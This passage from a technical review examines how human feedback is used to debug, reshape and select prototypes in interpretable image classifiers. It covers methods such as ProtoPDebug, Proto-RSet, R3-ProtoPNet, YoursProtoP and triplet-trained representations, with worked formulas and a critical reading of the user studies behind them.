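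The high agreement is encouraging, but the question was easy. Participants only had to tell a bird from its surroundings, not decide whether a particular patch of wing was the right one. The 80% rule also protected the network from individual mistakes.

The X-ray experiment tested debugging on a severe confound. The task was to tell patients with COVID-19 from people with healthy lungs, and the test images came from different collections than the training images. ProtoPDebug raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54. If these figures are averages over the two classes, labeling every X-ray positive would also score about 0.26, and guessing at random would score about 0.49. In that case, debugging improved a network that was nearly useless on new data, but only to slightly better than guessing.

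The researchers provided the feedback themselves and rejected only obvious confounds, such as arms and areas outside the body. They suggest that a medical expert could improve the network further by indicating which parts of the lungs matter. That would also be a harder test of human feedback than rejecting obvious confounds.

### Choosing among equally good models

IAIA-BL, antitypes and ProtoPDebug all need more training before new feedback takes effect, and none guarantees that the confound will be gone. Proto-RSet, introduced in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025), avoids retraining the network by preparing many alternative models in advance. A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is below a chosen limit. Proto-RSet finds a model in this set that meets the user's demands.

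Describing every good ProtoPNet would be impossible in practice, so Proto-RSet fixes the backbone and the prototypes and varies only the final weights. It also sets to zero every weight that connects a prototype to a class other than its own. For 200 species with ten prototypes each, this leaves 2,000 weights instead of 400,000.

With everything else fixed, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and gradient descent can find the weights w* at the bottom. Near this point, a standard approximation describes how much the loss rises when the weights change to w:

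increase in loss ≈ ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. The acceptable models, whose loss stays within a set limit, form an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval. In most of their experiments, Donnelly and colleagues allowed a loss up to 10% above the minimum.

An example with two weights shows what happens when a user drops a prototype. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.00, so the limit is 1.10, and the woodpecker's two prototypes both have a weight of 1. If the weights change by a and b, the loss rises by

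0.25a² + 0.4ab + 0.25b²

Dropping the first prototype sets a = −1. If the other weight stays the same, the loss rises by 0.25, which puts the model outside the set. If the other weight increases by 0.8, the loss rises by only 0.09, and the model stays in the set. The middle term makes this possible. It is large when the two prototypes respond to similar pictures, so a larger weight on one can make up for removing the other. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' networks, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

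The models that remain after a deletion form a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can delete more prototypes in the same way. The user can also require a prototype by setting a minimum weight for it. This cuts the ellipsoid along a flat surface and leaves a shape that is harder to work with, so Proto-RSet handles these requirements last.

Sometimes no model in the set meets the user's demand. If the middle term in the example were 0.1ab, even the best adjustment would leave the loss 0.24 higher, and Proto-RSet would report that it can't remove the prototype. It can then add random patches from the training images as prototypes, recalculate the set and reapply all the user's earlier demands.

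Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 random prototypes from networks that classify birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones for each. Proto-RSet kept or slightly improved test accuracy in every case and took at most a few seconds per change. At least one simpler method that refits the final weights also kept its accuracy, although the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which one. Proto-RSet's main advantages are therefore its speed and its warnings.

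### When the system refuses

In a skin cancer network with 21 prototypes, Donnelly and colleagues found ten that either focused on something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet identified the tenth as necessary, and removing it anyway lowered accuracy to 57.9%. When they instead added 25 random patches as prototypes and rejected the nine that showed mainly background, they could remove all ten flawed prototypes and keep accuracy at 70.4%.

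The warning predicted the loss of accuracy, but it didn't show that the user's request was medically wrong, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. If a confound such as a ruler beside the lesion appeared in both sets, stopping the network from relying on it would lower test accuracy even though the network would then work better in another clinic.

This is a general weakness of limiting the training loss. The better a confound predicts the training labels, the more the loss rises without it, so Proto-RSet is most likely to block its removal when the confound is strongest. Donnelly and colleagues raised the limit in their user study from 10% to 20% above the minimum loss because they knew the training data contained a confound. Someone debugging a real network wouldn't know how far to raise it.

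### What users missed and what they removed by mistake

For the user study, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training picture of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and left the other 100 species unmarked. From the networks they trained, they chose one that did much better on the training pictures than on unmarked ones. They identified 27 of its 1,509 prototypes as clearly confounded, meaning that the prototype's box and its three closest matches all showed a square.

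Donnelly and colleagues recruited people through Prolific and told them to remove the prototypes that focused on coloured squares. The researchers rejected 20 of the 51 people who finished, because they had either found two or fewer of the 27 confounded prototypes or removed more than two prototypes from unmarked pictures. The researchers don't report how many people made each kind of mistake, or how many of the 27 each remaining participant found, so the average rate of misses is unknown. Only four people earned the bonus for correcting every error within 30 minutes.

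The 31 participants who passed the check took an average of 33.6 minutes to produce a corrected model and removed an average of 80.8 prototypes. The researchers' list had 27 targets, so even if every participant had found them all, about 54 removals per participant, or two thirds, would have been other prototypes.

Not all of these removals were plain mistakes. The list included only the clearest cases, and participants may have removed prototypes that showed part of a square along with part of a bird. The pay rules may also have encouraged them to remove too many. Participants lost the bonus if they missed even one target, but the check penalised extra removals only if they came from unmarked pictures.

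Donnelly and colleagues then applied each participant's removals with four methods and measured accuracy on unmarked pictures.

| Method | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Do removed prototypes stay out? |
|---|---|---|
| Set their weights to zero | −6.4 ± 2.9 | yes |
| Set their weights to zero, then retrain the final layer | −0.6 ± 0.6 | not always |
| ProtoPDebug | +0.8 ± 10.4 | not always |
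| Proto-RSet | −0.5 ± 0.7 | yes |

The margins are standard deviations across participants. ProtoPDebug had the best average, but its results were inconsistent, and some of its networks were much less accurate than the original. With Proto-RSet, the false alarms did little harm, probably because the network had hundreds of other prototypes. They could matter more in a network with few prototypes, like the one for skin cancer, which had only 21.

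Removing a confound didn't make Proto-RSet's networks better at recognising unmarked birds. One likely reason is that the confounded prototypes respond only weakly to images without a square, so deleting them changes little. The network also can't learn anything new about birds, because Proto-RSet leaves the backbone and remaining prototypes unchanged. With ProtoPDebug it can, which may explain why ProtoPDebug improved the F1 score in Bontempelli and colleagues' experiment.

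In a follow-up, Donnelly and colleagues gave ProtoPDebug and Proto-RSet the feedback from one participant, chosen at random from those who had found all 27 targets. They then counted the prototypes whose box was mostly covered by a coloured square. ProtoPDebug's network still had 21 of these, or 6.3% of its prototypes, and Proto-RSet's had 7, or 0.5%. The percentages exaggerate the difference because Proto-RSet's network used more prototypes, about 1,400 to ProtoPDebug's 330, judging by these figures.

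The seven prototypes left by Proto-RSet were ones the participant hadn't removed. The participant found every target on the strict list but missed some prototypes that counted as confounded under the looser rule. Proto-RSet would have removed them if asked, while ProtoPDebug doesn't guarantee removal. But the comparison gave ProtoPDebug only one round of feedback, though the method is designed for several. Gerstenberger and colleagues' method also left dozens of background prototypes after one round, but almost none after five.

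The instructions also described the confound to participants, and a bright square is easy to see. In practice, a user has to notice that something is wrong before searching for more examples of it.

### Correcting a model without understanding it

The studies by Bontempelli and colleagues and by Donnelly and colleagues show that people without special training can help correct a prototype network, provided the confound is visible. None of the four studies tested whether anyone understood the network better as a result. Barnett and colleagues measured accuracy and the location of activations, and Gerstenberger and colleagues had no human participants. Bontempelli and colleagues treat activation precision as a measure of interpretability, but a prototype can lie entirely on the bird without helping anyone predict the network's output.

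The experiments that tested understanding, such as those by Hase and Bansal and by Davoodi and colleagues, used models that nobody had corrected, so their results can't show whether correction makes models easier to understand.

Correction could even make a network harder to predict, although it makes the network better. If a network labels every bird with an orange square as a Rhinoceros Auklet, anyone who has seen the prototype can predict its answer. Once corrected, the network has to compare heads and wings instead, and people in Davoodi and colleagues' study often found such comparisons unconvincing.

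Researchers could test this by showing one group the original network's prototypes and another the corrected network's. Both groups would predict their network's output for new pictures, including some with the square or background of a different species. Each network would also need a comparison group that sees no prototypes, as in the experiment proposed for PW-Net.

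## Can a model learn to form prototypes the way people see them?

People can delete or rewrite a model's prototypes one at a time. Some researchers have instead trained models on people's judgments, so that the models learn which prototypes to form or what counts as similar. The resulting prototypes covered more of the bird and mixed fewer parts. There is much less evidence that people understand them better, because in one study a reward model scored the improvement, and in another the participants scored their own edits. The clearest benefit to people came from a study that trained on similarity judgments, but it used nearest neighbours rather than a prototype network.

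### Selecting models by how fast people can use them

To make a model interpretable, researchers usually optimise something a computer can count, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, replaced the count with a measurement of people. They treat interpretability as a prior, which is a preference among models that doesn't depend on how well each one fits the data X. The aim is to find the model M that maximises

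p(X | M) × p(M)

The first factor is high for any model whose accuracy passes a chosen threshold. The second is higher the faster people can work out the model's output from its input, a task called forward simulation. For each input, the score is a time limit minus the average time people take. If the limit is 60 seconds and people need 20 seconds with one decision tree and 30 with another, the trees score 40 and 30. If both are accurate enough, the first tree is favored by a ratio of 4 to 3.

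Timing people on every possible model would take far too many studies, so Lage and colleagues trained 500 sufficiently accurate trees for each dataset and timed people on only a few. After each test, they used a statistical model to estimate how fast people would be with the remaining trees, assuming that trees which rely on similar features take similar times. They used these estimates to choose the next tree to test, favouring those with a short or very uncertain expected time.

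They ran ten rounds of this on two tasks, with machine-learning researchers as participants. Nine people predicted whether a tree would call a mushroom poisonous, and seven predicted whether it would put a person's income above $50,000. Response times fell over the rounds. Practice could explain some of this, although one person who took the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster. The differences between trees were not statistically significant. In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, response times varied too much between people for the method to be practical.

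The search also favoured trees with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom task, but trees with few features for the income task. If that pattern is real, no single count captures what makes a tree easy to use. Simulations by Lage and colleagues support this, since choosing a model by the right measure on a few inputs often worked better than choosing it by the wrong measure on many. Purity and activation precision are easy to calculate for a prototype network, but they too may not match what helps people.

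This approach would need changes to work for prototypes. The participants saw the whole tree, so their response times show how easily they could follow it. But Davoodi and colleagues found that people can also easily follow a prototype network's final sum without seeing why the prototypes matched. Response times also don't show where a prototype should move during training, though they can help in choosing between finished networks.

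### Training on ratings

R3-ProtoPNet gets around this with a reward model trained to imitate human ratings. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) starts with a trained ProtoPNet for the 200 bird species. Six Mechanical Turk workers saw each picture with a prototype's activation overlaid and rated the highlighted area from 1 to 5. The picture's rating was the average of their scores.

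Li and colleagues instructed the workers to score an area 5 if more than 80% of it was on the bird, 4 if 50–80% was, 3 if 20–50% was, 2 if it was mostly off the bird, and 1 if it was completely off. Workers could then add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the highlighted body part was.

Li and colleagues collected 700 ratings and used 500 of them to train the reward model. They turned the ratings into comparisons by pairing rated pictures with one another and leaving out pairs whose ratings differed by less than half a point. This produced about 49,000 training pairs. The reward model gives each picture and activation a reward r between 0 and 1, and the probability that people rate picture A above picture B is

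e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

For example, rewards of 0.90 and 0.13 give a probability of about 68% that people rated the first picture higher. Training raises the reward of the picture that people rated higher and lowers the reward of the other. On pairs made from the remaining 200 ratings, the reward model gave the higher-rated picture the higher reward 90% of the time.

The reward model can then score all 2,000 prototypes without asking anyone. In the reweighing step, prototypes with low average rewards move through latent space to maximise

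Σ over training images of the same class [ r / (100d² + 1) ]

where d² is the squared distance from the prototype to the closest patch in the image. Suppose a class has two training images. The prototype's activation has a reward of 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second, and the closest patch in each is at a squared distance of 0.01. The total is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. If the prototype moves onto the first patch and ends up at a squared distance of 0.04 from the second, the total rises to 0.96, assuming the rewards stay the same. If it moves onto the second patch instead, the total falls to 0.48. The prototype therefore moves towards the patch that people would rate highly.

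This doesn't help a prototype that shows only background. The closest patches in every image are then background too, so all the rewards are low and none of those patches would make a good replacement. Li and colleagues replace such prototypes in a reselection step, which tries random patches from the same class until it finds one that no other prototype uses and whose average reward passes a threshold. In the networks with ten prototypes per class, reselection replaced between 276 and 384 of the 2,000 prototypes, and reweighing adjusted between 598 and 749.

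Both steps change the prototypes but not the rest of the network, so accuracy drops sharply. The last step therefore retrains the network with ProtoPNet's original loss. In the table, accuracy is for six networks combined, and the other columns are averages over the six.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average reward | Activation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 0.47 | 73.2% |
| After reselection and reweighing | 70.5% | 0.58 | 86.1% |
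| After retraining | 84.4% | 0.60 | 86.8% |

Individually, five of the six networks gained between 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points of accuracy, and the sixth lost 0.3. Some of the gain could come from the extra training, since Li and colleagues compared R3-ProtoPNet with the original network and not with one retrained without the new prototypes. The method also improved two more recent prototype networks, but by less.

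Retraining did not undo the improvement in activation precision. Background is a fairly weak confound in these bird pictures, which may be why the relapse that Bontempelli and colleagues warn of did not occur.

### Who judged the improvement?

The average reward rose by about 28%, but Li and colleagues had changed the prototypes to increase that same reward, and they did not ask people to rate the final prototypes. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs still makes mistakes. Because reselection keeps trying patches until one passes, it accepts both patches that people would like and patches that the reward model overrates. Averaging over all the training images in a class reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

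Activation precision doesn't depend on the reward model, so it is better evidence that the prototypes changed. However, it measures overlap with the bird, as does most of the rubric, so agreement between the two scores doesn't confirm that either measures understanding. An algorithm could have calculated most of each rating from the bird outlines that come with the dataset. People mainly added the extra point for a characteristic part, and neither score shows separately whether that judgment improved anything.

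The raters also didn't see the prototype next to the region it matched, so they judged where the activation fell rather than whether the region looked like the prototype. A prototype could get a 5 on every picture even if it covered the head in one and the wing in the next. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't capture this inconsistency, and that several highly rated prototypes still covered the same part.

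A poor reward model can also make the network worse. With only 100 ratings, the reward model was right on about 70% of test pairs, and the combined networks' accuracy fell to 77.7%, five points below the original. With 300 ratings, their accuracy was 83.1%, only slightly above the original.

Raters may also penalise useful features that are hard to recognise. Li and colleagues point out that a prototype network can classify by texture or contrast, which raters may not see in a highlighted patch. Training on the ratings would then make the network rely less on a useful feature because it looks odd to people.

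New raters could settle much of this fairly easily by rating prototypes from the original and retrained networks without knowing which network each came from. Training a third network on overlap scores calculated from the bird outlines would allow a comparison with ratings that need no people.

### Splitting prototypes that mix two parts

YoursProtoP addresses prototypes that mix different features, a problem that single-picture ratings miss. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) built it on PIP-Net, whose prototypes are channels, each shown to users as ten patches. If five of these patches show a bird's head and five show a wing, deleting the prototype would discard information about both, so YoursProtoP lets the user split it into two.

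First, the system duplicates the channel and its weights in the final layer, so the two copies initially respond to the same patches. The user then sorts the ten patches into concept A, concept B or "something else". The system also collects a reference set of patches that strongly activate other prototypes, so that the two copies don't start responding to everything.

Next, the system trains the two copies while the rest of the network stays frozen. A patch from concept A should activate the first copy, a patch from concept B the second, and a reference patch neither. With p for a copy's activation, which lies between 0 and 1, the losses are

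activation loss = −log p

deactivation loss = max(0, −log(1 − p) − κ)

Michalski and colleagues set κ to 0.1, so a reference patch adds no loss until p exceeds about 0.095. They also give the deactivation loss twice the weight of the activation loss.

A softmax makes the activations of all channels at each location add up to 1, so training the head copy to activate more on a head patch lowers the wing copy's activation there, without a separate loss. For example, if a head patch activates the original channel at 0.90, each copy activates at about 0.47 after the duplication, and the activation loss for the head copy is 0.75. As training raises the head copy's activation to 0.95, its loss falls to 0.05, and the wing copy's activation can be at most 0.05.

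Once the copies have separated, the system resets and briefly retrains their weights in the final layer. A head and a wing can then count towards different species, so the split changes the model's computation as well as its explanation.

A network can have hundreds of prototypes, so an algorithm suggests which ones to split. It links a prototype's patches when their vectors are similar, then looks for groups in which every patch is linked to every other. A prototype with two such groups is a candidate, and the algorithm ranks the candidates by how far apart the groups are.

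But this search can find a mixture only if its parts are already separate in latent space. If a network gives heads and stomachs nearly identical vectors, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' attack, the algorithm finds one tight group and doesn't flag the prototype, though a person would notice the problem at once. The user might therefore never see the worst mismatches.

### What the 54 participants saw

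Michalski and colleagues tested the system with 54 people recruited through Prolific, 18 for each of three datasets. Participants saw the ten prototypes the algorithm ranked as most inconsistent. They decided whether each prototype was inconsistent and, if it was, sorted its patches. After the system made the splits, they compared each of the two new prototypes with the original.

| Pictures | Prototypes called inconsistent | New prototypes called more consistent | Agreement between users |
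|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The 92% in the first column covers only PIP-Net's ten most suspect bird prototypes, the only ones participants saw, so it can't be read as the rate for all of them. The question also made "inconsistent" an easy answer. Participants had to say whether they could split the images into at least two groups, and were told that the prototype was inconsistent if they could. Most sets of ten photographs can be divided somehow, for example by colour or by the direction the bird faces.

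The second column is encouraging, because participants could have found that the system hadn't captured their sorting. However, they knew from the final question which images came from their own classification, and people who have just spent several minutes sorting patches may want to see an improvement. Michalski and colleagues didn't include a sham split or ask other people to compare the prototypes without knowing their origin.

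Agreement between users is better evidence that the groups were not arbitrary. For birds and cars, participants who sorted the same prototype mostly put the patches into the same groups, so one person's split would probably make sense to another. Agreement was much weaker for pets. Two people who sort patches at random into two equal groups would agree about half the time, although the "something else" option makes the exact chance level uncertain. Michalski and colleagues suggest that many pet prototypes mixed more than two concepts, so people had to choose which two to separate. They propose splitting such prototypes in several rounds but did not test this.

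The bird pictures have labelled body parts, so the purity of prototypes can be measured objectively. Splitting raised the purity of the ten chosen prototypes from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But these splits used groups found by the algorithm, with no human sorting, so the result shows that splitting works but not that it needed people's judgment. Michalski and colleagues cite an average purity of 0.92 for PIP-Net with this backbone, so splitting seems to have brought some of the worst prototypes close to the usual level.

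Splitting may be harmful if users do it too much. On FunnyBirds, an artificial dataset of birds assembled from 26 parts, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, while most of the gain in consistency came from the first few splits. One successful split separated "red wing with leg" from "leg only". Both new prototypes are consistent, but the first still combines two parts, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the wing or the leg mattered more.

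None of these measurements tests whether the splits help people use the prototypes. Pardyl and colleagues' matching task would be a good way to test that. If splitting helps, people who didn't do the sorting should find the right region more often with the split prototypes than with the originals.

### Teaching the latent space what looks similar

Ratings and splits leave most of the latent space as it was, whereas similarity judgments can reshape all of it. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, showed people a reference picture and two others and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. They call each answer a triplet. For every triplet, training adds the loss

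max(0, d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1)

where d is the distance in latent space. Suppose the chosen picture is at a distance of 2.0 from the reference and the rejected one at 1.5. The network disagrees with the person, and the loss is 1.5. Training reduces it until the rejected picture is at least 1.0 further away than the chosen one.

Liu and colleagues add this triplet loss to the usual classification loss and weight the two equally. The network could learn what looks similar from the triplets alone, but it needs the classification loss to learn to assign classes. Without the triplets, it would be an ordinary classifier, and its nearest examples might look wrong to people.

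One could also train two networks, one to classify and another to choose examples that look similar. Liu and colleagues reject this because the examples would come from a different latent space than the prediction. They call the result persuasion rather than justification. Jacovi and Goldberg raise the same concern about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. With a single latent space, an example at least reflects the distances in the network that makes the prediction.

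Liu and colleagues tested the method on pictures of two butterfly and two moth species, with 4,000 triplets from 80 people, and on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, with 2,000 triplets from 100 people. People chose the picture from the wrong class in about 16% of the answers for the insects and 21% for the X-rays. Liu and colleagues also trained versions without these triplets, but those versions learned people's sense of similarity only where it agreed with the labels.

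In the main experiment, participants saw a new picture next to one example from each class and decided which class it belonged to. The examples were either random or the ones nearest to the new picture in a network's latent space. Participants didn't see the network's prediction.

| How the examples were chosen | Correct, butterflies and moths | Correct, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
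| Nearest in an ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest after training on triplets | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The gains of 17.8% and 13.2% in the abstract are percentage-point gains over random examples. The gains over the ordinary classifier's examples were 34.8 and 15.3 points.

The ordinary classifier classified 97.5% of the insect pictures correctly, yet people scored 17 points lower with its nearest examples than with random ones. For the X-rays, its examples were about as useful as random ones. An accurate network can therefore measure similarity in a way that misleads people. Davoodi and colleagues found the same weakness in the matches of prototype networks.

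### Better decisions without much better matches

Liu and colleagues found that training on triplets did little to make the examples look more like the new picture, so visual similarity may not explain these gains. Participants saw the nearest same-class example from each network and chose the one closer to the new picture. They preferred the example from the network trained on triplets 53.2% of the time for insects and 51.6% of the time for X-rays, where 50% would mean no preference. The insect result was only just statistically significant, and the X-ray result was not significant.

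The improvement may come from the wrong-class example. To classify the picture, people have to see that it looks more like the example from its own class than the one from the wrong class. Participants never judged how similar the wrong-class examples looked to the picture, so the study can't show whether the triplets made those examples less confusing.

The X-ray network also may not have learned much about what people find similar. In Liu and colleagues' table, versions trained on triplets predicted 56–60% of people's answers to new triplets, compared with 57–59% for the ordinary classifiers. Their text gives 72% for the best version. If the table is correct, it is hard to attribute a 15-point gain in people's decisions to a better model of human similarity.

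A control experiment on artificial insects, with a formula for similarity in place of a person, suggests that the human judgments matter. In one version, Liu and colleagues created the triplets from the class labels alone, assuming that pictures from the same class are more similar. The simulated person then classified 72% of the insects correctly, compared with 90% when given an ordinary classifier's examples. In another version, both candidates in each triplet came from the same class, so the answers contained no information about the labels, and accuracy was 96%. The benefit in this setting therefore came from the information about similarity.

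But in the butterfly task, simulated participants predicted the scores of real ones poorly. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues used a network trained only on triplets to simulate participants. It scored 87.5% with examples from either of the two networks they later used. Real participants scored 95.3% with examples from one network and 60.5% with examples from the other.

The size of that gap is also uncertain, because the insect test set had only 40 pictures and the results come from one chosen network of each kind. The tiny p-value (4 × 10⁻¹⁹) shows that the gap is not an accident of which people took part, but another training run or another 40 pictures might not produce a gap of 35 points.

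Another condition in Liu and colleagues' study shows why good decisions are weak evidence of understanding. They paired the nearest example from the predicted class with the *furthest* example from the other class. With the network trained on triplets, people's accuracy rose to 97.8% for insects and 90.0% for X-rays. This selection steers people towards the network's prediction without displaying it, which helps when the network is right but would steer them just as firmly towards a wrong answer. They used it to test the latent space and advise against using it in practice.

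A prototype network could use triplets in much the same way, because its scores also depend on distances in latent space. But people would have to compare patches instead of whole pictures, since they may find two birds similar because of their colour when the network is comparing their heads. Researchers would also need to ask people about prototypes and their matches after training, since better decisions alone wouldn't show that the matches had become clearer.

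### Separating colour from shape

A triplet records which picture a person chose, but not whether they chose it for its colour or its shape. *Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with interactive Concept Swapping Networks (iCSNs), which have separate prototypes for each kind of property.

An iCSN turns a picture into a vector, and several small networks each extract one property from it, such as colour, shape or size. Each property has its own set of prototype slots. The colour slots might come to stand for red, green, blue and yellow. The network compares the extracted colour with each of these slots and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1. During training, a setting called the temperature falls in steps, which makes the largest share dominate. If three slots have similarities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first gets a share of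 46% at a temperature of 1 and 99% at a temperature of 0.1. The final description of the picture is then close to a list such as "blue, triangle, large".

People contribute by pairing pictures and saying which properties they share. Suppose a light blue triangle and a dark blue circle are paired as sharing their colour. The network swaps the colour parts of its descriptions of the two pictures, then redraws each picture from the result. If the colour slots also held shape information, the triangle would look partly like a circle and the loss would be high. Training therefore pushes the network to keep colour and shape separate, and to use one slot for both shades of blue.

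The network draws a prototype image for each slot, such as a typical blue object, instead of taking one from the training data. The user can check whether the image makes sense. Users can also set rules that tell the network never to detect a certain slot's concept, or always to detect it in a chosen set of pictures. If a new colour appears, they can assign it to an unused slot.

An iCSN's explanation could help a viewer in a way that clearer patches can't, because it identifies the property that two wings share, while ProtoPNet's shows only that they matched. However, the method is much harder to apply to real wings. Stammer and colleagues developed it on single geometric shapes against a plain background, where each object has exactly one colour, shape and size. Whoever pairs the pictures has to know the relevant properties, and a bird's wing may have several colours and a pattern without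 an agreed name.

Stammer and colleagues also simulated the user's feedback, so their experiments don't show whether real people would interpret the slots correctly or notice a wrong one. The simulation starts with the information that a slot is supposed to mean "blue", but a real user has to work this out from the images the network draws.

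## What biases does human input introduce?

When people choose, delete or rate prototypes, their habits and beliefs introduce biases. Some of these biases end up in the model, for example when nobody picks a prototype for the rarer forms of a class. Others distort studies of human involvement, making it look more or less helpful than it is. Much of the evidence comes from research on other systems, so it is often unclear how large these biases are in prototype networks.

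### Choosing the clearest cases

In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first arranged photographs of everyday objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable. They then showed the robot as few photographs as they felt necessary and told it whether each object was graspable. (The robot didn't learn anything.) Twenty people began with the object they had placed as most graspable, and six with the least graspable. Nobody began near the boundary between the two classes, and most explained that they wanted to start with clear examples.

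This habit makes sense in a lesson. Two objects that differ only slightly in graspability may differ much more in colour, and the learner can't tell which property the labels refer to. Khan and colleagues calculate the expected error of a learner who has seen one example from each class:

expected error = [(a − ½)² + (½ − b)² + c] / [2 × (a − b + c)]

Here a and b are the graspability of the two examples on a scale from 0 to 1, with the boundary at ½. The total difference between the examples in irrelevant properties is c. If c is 3, the two most extreme examples give an error of 44%, while two examples right at the boundary give 50%, which is no better than guessing. Without irrelevant properties (c = 0), the two most extreme examples give an error of 25%, and two examples very close to the boundary give almost none.

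Prototypes, however, have to represent a whole class rather than introduce it. Participants went on to show the robot about eight objects on average, many starting with the extremes and moving toward the middle. Someone who can pick only one or two prototypes per class has to stop at the clear examples.

The experiment is indirect evidence about prototype networks, because it didn't involve one and the most graspable object is an extreme case rather than a typical one. It is still reasonable to expect people who pick prototypes by hand to neglect unusual cases.

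### Covering the whole class

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, propose a way to choose prototypes that takes unusual cases into account. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each prototype and count the cases inside it as covered. An algorithm then looks for the set of prototypes with the lowest total of

cases left uncovered + cases covered by the wrong class + λ × number of prototypes

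The researchers usually set λ to 1 divided by the number of cases, so that the number of prototypes matters only for breaking ties. They use the same radius for every prototype because one large ball could cover a class and hide the variety within it.

For a collection of handwritten digits, the most accurate set of prototypes had only 7 for the 1,005 ones but 493 for the 1,194 zeros, because people's zeros vary much more. The prototypes for sevens included some with a serif and some without. A person who picked the same number of examples for each digit would have too many ones or too few zeros.

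Suppose a class contains 100 pictures of woodpeckers, 80 of adults and 20 of duller juveniles. Any adult prototype covers all the adults, and any juvenile prototype covers all the juveniles. Suppose also that people rate how well each prototype represents a woodpecker, giving adults 4.5 out of 5 and juveniles 3.0.

| Prototypes | Pictures covered | Bien and Tibshirani's total (λ = 0.01) | Average rating |
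|---|---|---|---|
| Two adults | 80 | 20.02 | 4.50 |
| One adult, one juvenile | 100 | 0.02 | 3.75 |

The two adults get the better rating even though the second adds nothing to the coverage. People asked only how well each prototype represents its class, as in Vamshi and Yang's study, would therefore favour the less complete set.

The effect on the network depends on how much of it can still train. Suppose a new juvenile woodpecker is at a squared distance of 3 from each adult woodpecker prototype, 1.5 from each of two sparrow prototypes and 0.1 from a juvenile woodpecker prototype. With ProtoPNet's formula and a weight of 1 for each prototype's own class, two adult prototypes give the woodpecker class a score of 0.58, which is lower than the sparrow class's 1.02. If a juvenile prototype replaces one of the adult prototypes, the woodpecker score rises to 2.69.

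If the latent space can change, the network may learn to place juveniles near the adult prototypes. Accuracy then recovers, but the explanation for recognising a juvenile is a picture of an adult. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the prototypes cover the class in a way people can follow.

### Showing what the prototypes miss

Algorithms can neglect unusual cases too. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced MMD-critic, which chooses prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the data. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) sets out, it looks for the lowest value of

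MMD² = average similarity among prototypes − 2 × average similarity between prototypes and data + average similarity among data

The averages include each item's similarity to itself. In the woodpecker example, suppose similarity is 1 within an age group and 0 between the groups. Two adults then score 1 − 1.6 + 0.68 = 0.08, and one adult with one juvenile scores 0.5 − 1 + 0.68 = 0.18. The two adults get the lower, better score because a set that is half juvenile overstates the share of juveniles in the class. With three prototypes, the best set is two adults and one juvenile, which scores 0.04.

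MMD-critic also selects "criticisms", cases the prototypes represent poorly. A juvenile would be an obvious criticism of the two adults. Showing it would warn viewers that some woodpeckers look different, without changing the prototypes.

The evidence that criticisms help people is mixed. According to *SAMOSA* (2025), participants in Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's pilot study classified new cases most accurately when they saw both prototypes and criticisms. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), however, people scored 50.64 with MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms and 53.18 with its prototypes alone. They scored 57.06 when both kinds of example were chosen by attacking the classifier. These prototypes were pictures that the classifier still got right after ten steps of the attack, and the criticisms were pictures that it got wrong after one. The choice of criticisms may therefore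 matter more than whether people see any. These studies used examples to summarise data or explain ordinary classifiers, so their results may not apply to prototype networks.

Hand-picked prototypes can leave out whole groups of examples. A practical remedy is to let an algorithm divide each class into groups and ask a person to pick a clear example from each. Someone also has to decide how rare a form can be before the model leaves it out, because a set that includes rare forms can be too large for anyone to read through. Bien and Tibshirani's most accurate set of digits had 3,372 prototypes for 7,291 training images, and most of those prototypes covered only themselves.

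### Better pictures for the same computation

An appealing picture can also hide what a network is doing. For example, changing the picture used to display a prototype doesn't change any similarity scores.

Training on ratings can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose two networks highlight the same wing, but one responds to its shape and the other to image compression, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. Raters see the same highlight and give both networks the same score, so a reward model trained on these scores gives no advantage to the network that uses shape. The classification loss then favours whichever feature predicts the labels better. Training to please raters could also remove strange-looking prototypes, which give viewers a reason to be suspicious.

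The claim that human ratings make the problem harder to notice is an inference, because the prototypes in Hoffmann and colleagues' study were chosen by a machine. Li and colleagues' results for R3-ProtoPNet neither confirm the claim nor rule it out, because they rely on activation precision, which measures where in an image a prototype responds but not what it responds to.

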